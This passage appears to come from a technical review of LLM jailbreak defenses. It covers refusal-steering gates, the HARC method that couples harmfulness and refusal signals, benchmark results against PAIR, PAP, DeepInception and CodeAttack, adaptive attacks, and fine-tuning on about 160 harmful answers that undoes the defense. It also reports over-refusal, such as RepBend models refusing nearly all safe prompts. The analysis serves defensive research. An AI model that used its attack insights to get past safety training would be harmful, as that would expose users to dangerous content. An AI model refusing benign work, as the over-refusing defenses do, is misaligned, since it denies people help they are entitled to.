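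CounterSteer can stay on because it changes only retrieved text, which the agent should usually treat as information, not instructions. On a standard set of agent tasks, the five defended models kept 93–100% of their normal performance, although performance fell more on some tasks that required reasoning over the retrieved text. Refusal steering, by contrast, acts on the user's own request. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, always-on refusal steering made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of benign prompts, so removing the gate isn't realistic there.

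### The missing comparison

None of these four studies isolates the effect of using one direction for both the gate and the refusal vector. *Revisiting JBShield* compares several attacks on a defense that uses the same vectors for detection and steering, then replaces it with a detector that doesn't steer. The comparison between CAST and the write-site gate on Falcon-Mamba keeps the detector fixed, but both versions use a separate refusal vector. Chua and colleagues compare whole defenses that differ in many ways, and Russinovich's study has no gate.

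A direct test would use one model and one refusal vector with two gates. One gate would use the refusal direction, and the other would use a harmfulness direction taken from the last token of the request. Both would be set to flag the same fraction of benign prompts, and each would face an adaptive attack with the same budget. For every attacked prompt, researchers would record whether the model refused without steering, whether the gate opened, and whether the model would have refused with the vector always on. If using one direction for both detection and steering is the problem, the refusal-direction gate should stay shut much more often than the other gate on prompts that the model fails to refuse without steering but would refuse with the vector always on.

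## Would it be better to tie harmfulness and refusal together in training?

Separate-direction designs try to keep an attack on one signal from affecting the other. Chua and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), published in July 2026, trains a model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests. The fine-tuned model has to refuse by itself, because HARC uses no gate and adds no vector while the model runs.

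The argument for tying harmfulness and refusal together starts from measurements of untrained Llama, where DAN suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, and PAIR did the reverse. If either signal could cause a refusal, both attacks would fail, and an attacker would have to suppress both signals. A separate harmfulness gate can also use a harmfulness signal that survives an attack, but it needs a well-chosen threshold and a working refusal vector. Training could avoid both requirements by building the connection into the model.

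### How HARC trains a model

HARC trains a small set of added weights, about 1% as many as the model has. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the similarity between the activation at a later template token and the refusal direction. This is a hinge loss, so each penalty shrinks as its similarity rises and stays at zero once the similarity reaches 0.5. A prompt like DAN with a p_harm of 0.5 and a p_ref of 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from refusal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which penalizes any positive similarity.

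HARC applies the same losses to the model's answers. It averages the activations over the first 32 answer tokens and compares the average with harmfulness and refusal directions computed from answers. Another loss trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and a final one keeps its word probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original model's. This last loss has ten times the weight of each of the others.

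To choose layers, HARC computes a score from four cosines:

score = (1 − |cos(H, R)|) × (1 − |cos(H′, R′)|) × |cos(H, H′)| × |cos(R, R′)|

H and R are the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt, and H′ and R′ are the corresponding directions from the answer. A layer scores highly if its harmfulness and refusal directions are far apart but each stays similar between the prompt and the answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the last three cosines are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.30 at layer 27, and 0.42, 0.19 and 0.10 at layer 12. If cos(H, R) is 0.1 at both layers, layer 27 scores about 0.026 and layer 12 about 0.010. HARC excludes layers near either end of the model, so it trains layers 21–24 in Qwen and 25–28 in Llama 3.1 8B.

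Training changes the activations, so directions computed at the start become outdated. Every 200 steps, HARC computes new directions and averages them with the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of 30% and the old ones 70%. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* found that models trained against a fixed harmfulness probe shifted their activations across the probe's boundary and kept producing mostly harmful text. Retraining the probes during training reduced harmful answers substantially.

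### Results on four attacks

Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), then subtracted 1 from the average grade and divided by 4. They call the result an attack success rate, but it is an average score, not the share of attacks that succeeded. A value of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers fully complied and the rest declined, or that every answer got a 2. The CAST figures from the same study use the same scale. Each cell gives the result before and after HARC.

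| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.605 → 0.047 |
| PAP | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.647 → 0.095 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.208 → 0.013 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
| Mean of the four attacks | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |
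| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% | 4.8% → 6.5% | 0.4% → 3.5% |

On the two smaller models, HARC made attacks much less successful and reduced refusals of safe prompts on XSTest, while average scores on general ability tests hardly changed. Other training methods had more trouble achieving all three. RepBend, which pushes activations for harmful content away from their usual values, got a mean attack score of 0.078 on Llama and 0.019 on Qwen, but the models refused 87.8% and 100% of the safe prompts. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor safe answers over unsafe ones, got 0.067 on Llama, but the model refused 48.8% of the safe prompts.

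Over-refusal rose on the two larger models. On CoCoNot, a second set of benign prompts, it went from 2.0% to 7.4% on Llama 70B and from 2.7% to 14.8% on Qwen 72B. These increases are far smaller than RepBend's, but they still weaken the claim that HARC avoids the usual trade-off.

The coupling losses also account for only part of the improvement. Chua and colleagues trained versions without them, using just the refusal text and the term that preserves harmless answers. Averaged over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack, the score on Llama 8B fell from 0.492 to 0.233 without coupling and to 0.120 with the full method. On Qwen 7B, it fell from 0.631 to 0.400 and 0.173, respectively. Training without coupling therefore produced about 70% of the improvement on Llama and half of it on Qwen.

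#### Why CodeAttack still works

CodeAttack prompts stayed close to benign ones after training, in both models and at both the prompt and the answer. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the prompts having almost no projection on either direction, which leaves the coupling loss almost nothing to amplify, but the mathematics doesn't support this explanation. If p is the cosine between an activation h and a fixed direction, the gradient of p with respect to h has length √(1 − p²)/‖h‖, which for a given ‖h‖ is largest when p is zero. A CodeAttack prompt labeled as harmful would therefore produce a strong training signal.

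A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts. The model learned to raise both signals on plainly harmful requests and keep them low on harmless ones, and requests disguised as code look more like the harmless ones. If so, adding disguised requests to the training data might help more than changing the loss. Chua and colleagues similarly suggest including such attacks when computing the directions.

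*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) draws a related distinction for encoded prompts. An encoding may leave the harmfulness signal intact but stop the model from using it, or it may damage the signal itself. The first problem calls for a better connection between the signal and refusal, and the second for more or better safety data. Refusal rates alone can't show which problem a model has. HARC mainly addresses the weak connection, while CodeAttack seems to be a case of a damaged signal.

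### Linked signals or a single shared signal?

HARC deliberately brings harmfulness and refusal closer together, which seems to contradict the case against shared directions. Whether it does depends on if training gives the model two ways to reach a refusal or reduces two signals to one.

In the worked example, suppression lowers a projection from 6 to 2, and the untrained model refuses if its refusal projection is at least 4. Suppose a linked model refuses if either its harmfulness projection or its refusal projection is at least 4, and a single-signal model copies its refusal projection from its harmfulness projection.

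| What the attack suppresses | Harmfulness | Refusal before any copying | Untrained model | Linked model | Single-signal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmfulness only | 2 | 6 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Refusal only | 6 | 2 | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both | 2 | 2 | Answers | Answers | Answers |

The linked model is safer than the untrained one because an attacker has to suppress both signals. The single-signal model fixes one weakness but creates another, because an attack on harmfulness now removes refusal as well. Linking also makes the model refuse benign prompts that happen to have a high projection on either direction, so HARC has to train both signals down on harmless prompts too.

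A real example of the single-signal design comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*. In 12 models, they found that the direction for answering and the direction for judging a prompt benign were nearly perpendicular. They then edited the weights of selected layers so that, for every input,

new answer projection = k × benign projection

where k adjusts for the different spreads of the two projections. Suppose k is 1. A harmful prompt with a benign projection of −2 and an answer projection of 3 now gets an answer projection of −2, which favors refusal. But if a jailbreak raises the benign projection to 2, the answer projection also becomes 2, even if it was −4 before the edit. The layer has overwritten its own evidence for refusing.

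LLM-VA raised the average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.77 on a set of prompts, many of which the original models had handled wrongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling may give attackers a new way to bypass the alignment by manipulating the model's safety judgment. They leave adaptive attacks to future work. The edit changes only some layers, so other layers may still provide independent evidence.

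#### Which kind of model does HARC produce?

The HARC loss doesn't require either arrangement. It adds separate penalties for harmfulness and refusal, and neither penalty depends on the other signal. A model could satisfy the loss by learning to compute refusal from harmfulness, by keeping two routes to refusal, or by raising both signals from some earlier feature, in which case an attack on that feature could remove both.

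Chua and colleagues' plots contain evidence for both interpretations. Two results are consistent with a single shared signal. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose substantially in the trained layers and stayed higher in the layers after them. In the answers, the points for harmful requests, DAN and PAIR collapsed onto one diagonal line, so either projection largely predicted the other.

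At the same time, harmful prompts moved further from benign ones, and DAN and PAIR moved toward the harmful group on both directions. PAIR is more informative because it had suppressed harmfulness in untrained Llama. If training had only made refusal copy the old harmfulness signal, PAIR should have become more successful, but its score fell from 0.470 to 0.060. The model may have kept a second route to refusal, or it may have learned to recognize PAIR prompts as harmful. Researchers could test this by lowering one signal at a time in the trained model and checking whether it still refuses.

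### Larger margins and closer directions

Suppose the model is linked, so the attacker has to lower both projections by a margin m. The formula for two directions with cosine q gives a shortest change of m√(2/(1 + q)). Training can lengthen this change by widening the margins or shorten it by bringing the directions together.

| Margin | Cosine | Shortest change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.11 |
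| 2.68 | 0.8 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4.22 |

When the cosine rises from 0 to 0.8, the margins have to grow by 34% to keep the distance the same. Even if two perpendicular directions merged completely, a margin increase of more than 41% would give the attacker a longer distance to cover. On this measure, HARC could easily make attacks harder while making the directions more alike.

The gain is smaller when measured by the number of attempts an attacker needs. The random rewordings in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 2. With two independent projections and margins of 2, about 2.5% of rewordings cross both, so an attacker needs about 40 tries on average. If training merges the projections and doubles the margin to 4, about 2.3% succeed, which takes about 44 tries. The distance grows by 41%, but the number of tries by only about 10%.

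Training can also widen the margin without making attacks harder. If it stretches the activations so that harmful prompts end up twice as far from benign ones, rewordings may also move them twice as far. If rewordings shift a merged projection with a standard deviation of 4, an attacker needs only about 6 tries to overcome a margin of 4. Plots of harmful and benign prompts can't reveal this problem because they don't show how far attackers' changes move the trained model's activations.

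The harmfulness and refusal directions come from different tokens, so the measured cosine between them is only an indirect guide here, as it is for directions from different layers.

### What the answer adds to the prompt

A gate that uses only the prompt, as in CAST, can't respond to a harmful answer. Signals from the answer give the defense another chance to detect an attack. They are also harder for an attacker to avoid, because the attacker can disguise the request but succeeds only if the answer contains the harmful information.

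Some evidence suggests that these signals reflect harmfulness and not just a coming refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a classifier on the answer activations of diffusion language models, which refine many words of an answer together instead of writing them in order. The median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.008 for benign requests that it refused, the opposite of what a classifier that only detected refusals would give. However, a tenth of the benign refusals scored above 0.917, so refusal also seems to influence the score in some cases.

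A signal in the answer is useful only if the model or the defense can still act on it. In the untrained models, the refusal signal apparently returned too late, so HARC tries to make the model respond sooner. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) places the opening of a harmful answer after a harmful prompt and trains the model to continue with a refusal. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) goes further and trains the model mainly on whether its output is safe, so it can, for example, give general help with a biology question but leave out dangerous detail.

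The HARC experiments provide only modest evidence for training on both the prompt and the answer. The table lists the CodeAttack score first, followed by the share of safe XSTest prompts refused.

| Coupling applied to | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.390 / 6.5% | 0.490 / 9.6% |
| Prompt only | 0.270 / 3.9% | 0.270 / 5.7% |
| Answer only | 0.220 / 7.8% | 0.330 / 10.4% |
| Both | 0.290 / 3.5% | 0.340 / 2.6% |

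CodeAttack hides the harmfulness of the prompt, so answer training should help most there. It did on Llama, but on both models the full method, which combines prompt and answer training, did worse than either alone. CodeAttack also makes the answer look like ordinary programming, which may weaken the answer signal. The clearest advantage of combining the two is lower over-refusal, though on Llama the difference from prompt-only training is about one prompt.

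### Adaptive attacks and access to the weights

Chua and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the coupling and tries to lower both signals. All four attacks in their main results predate HARC. Retraining HARC with three random seeds gave similar scores, but this shows only that the results are stable against those attacks.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* how much a trained defense's results can depend on the kind of test. They used Mistral 7B to study R2D2, a method that keeps updating the attacks it trains a model on. For the adaptive tests, they generated new attacks against each version of the model.

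| Training step | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

Earlier, at steps 50 and 100, the fixed attacks never succeeded, but the model refused every safe prompt. HARC had low over-refusal on the smaller models, so it didn't get its scores by refusing everything. It could still have a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks like the one in R2D2. Other kinds of attack are also a concern, because *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* found that when models were trained to resist one family of attacks, others still succeeded at least 10% of the time.

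An attacker who can change the weights can get around HARC more easily. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning the HARC version of Llama 8B on about 160 harmful answers returned it to the original model's behavior. Ordinary refusal training failed after about as many, while Circuit Breakers, which redirects more of the activation, remained partly effective until about 400. They attribute both HARC's weakness and its small effect on other abilities to the small subspace it changes.

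Microsoft has published the HARC weights for both smaller models, but the original Llama and Qwen weights are also public, so an attacker can use those instead. The 160-example result matters more for a company that keeps its weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model. Such a company could add a term that protects the refusal directions during fine-tuning, as *RefusalGuard* (2026) does, but this works only while the company controls the training procedure.

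A separate detector might also keep working after fine-tuning that undoes the link, as the harmfulness signal did in tests by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, though they didn't test a model trained with HARC. A company that wanted both protections would need to choose the detector's layer carefully, because in the layers HARC trained and later ones, the harmfulness direction is closer to the refusal direction than it was before training. Earlier layers changed little, but in Llama 8B the two directions already nearly coincide around layer 12. The layers from about 20 to 24 look like the most promising place to start.
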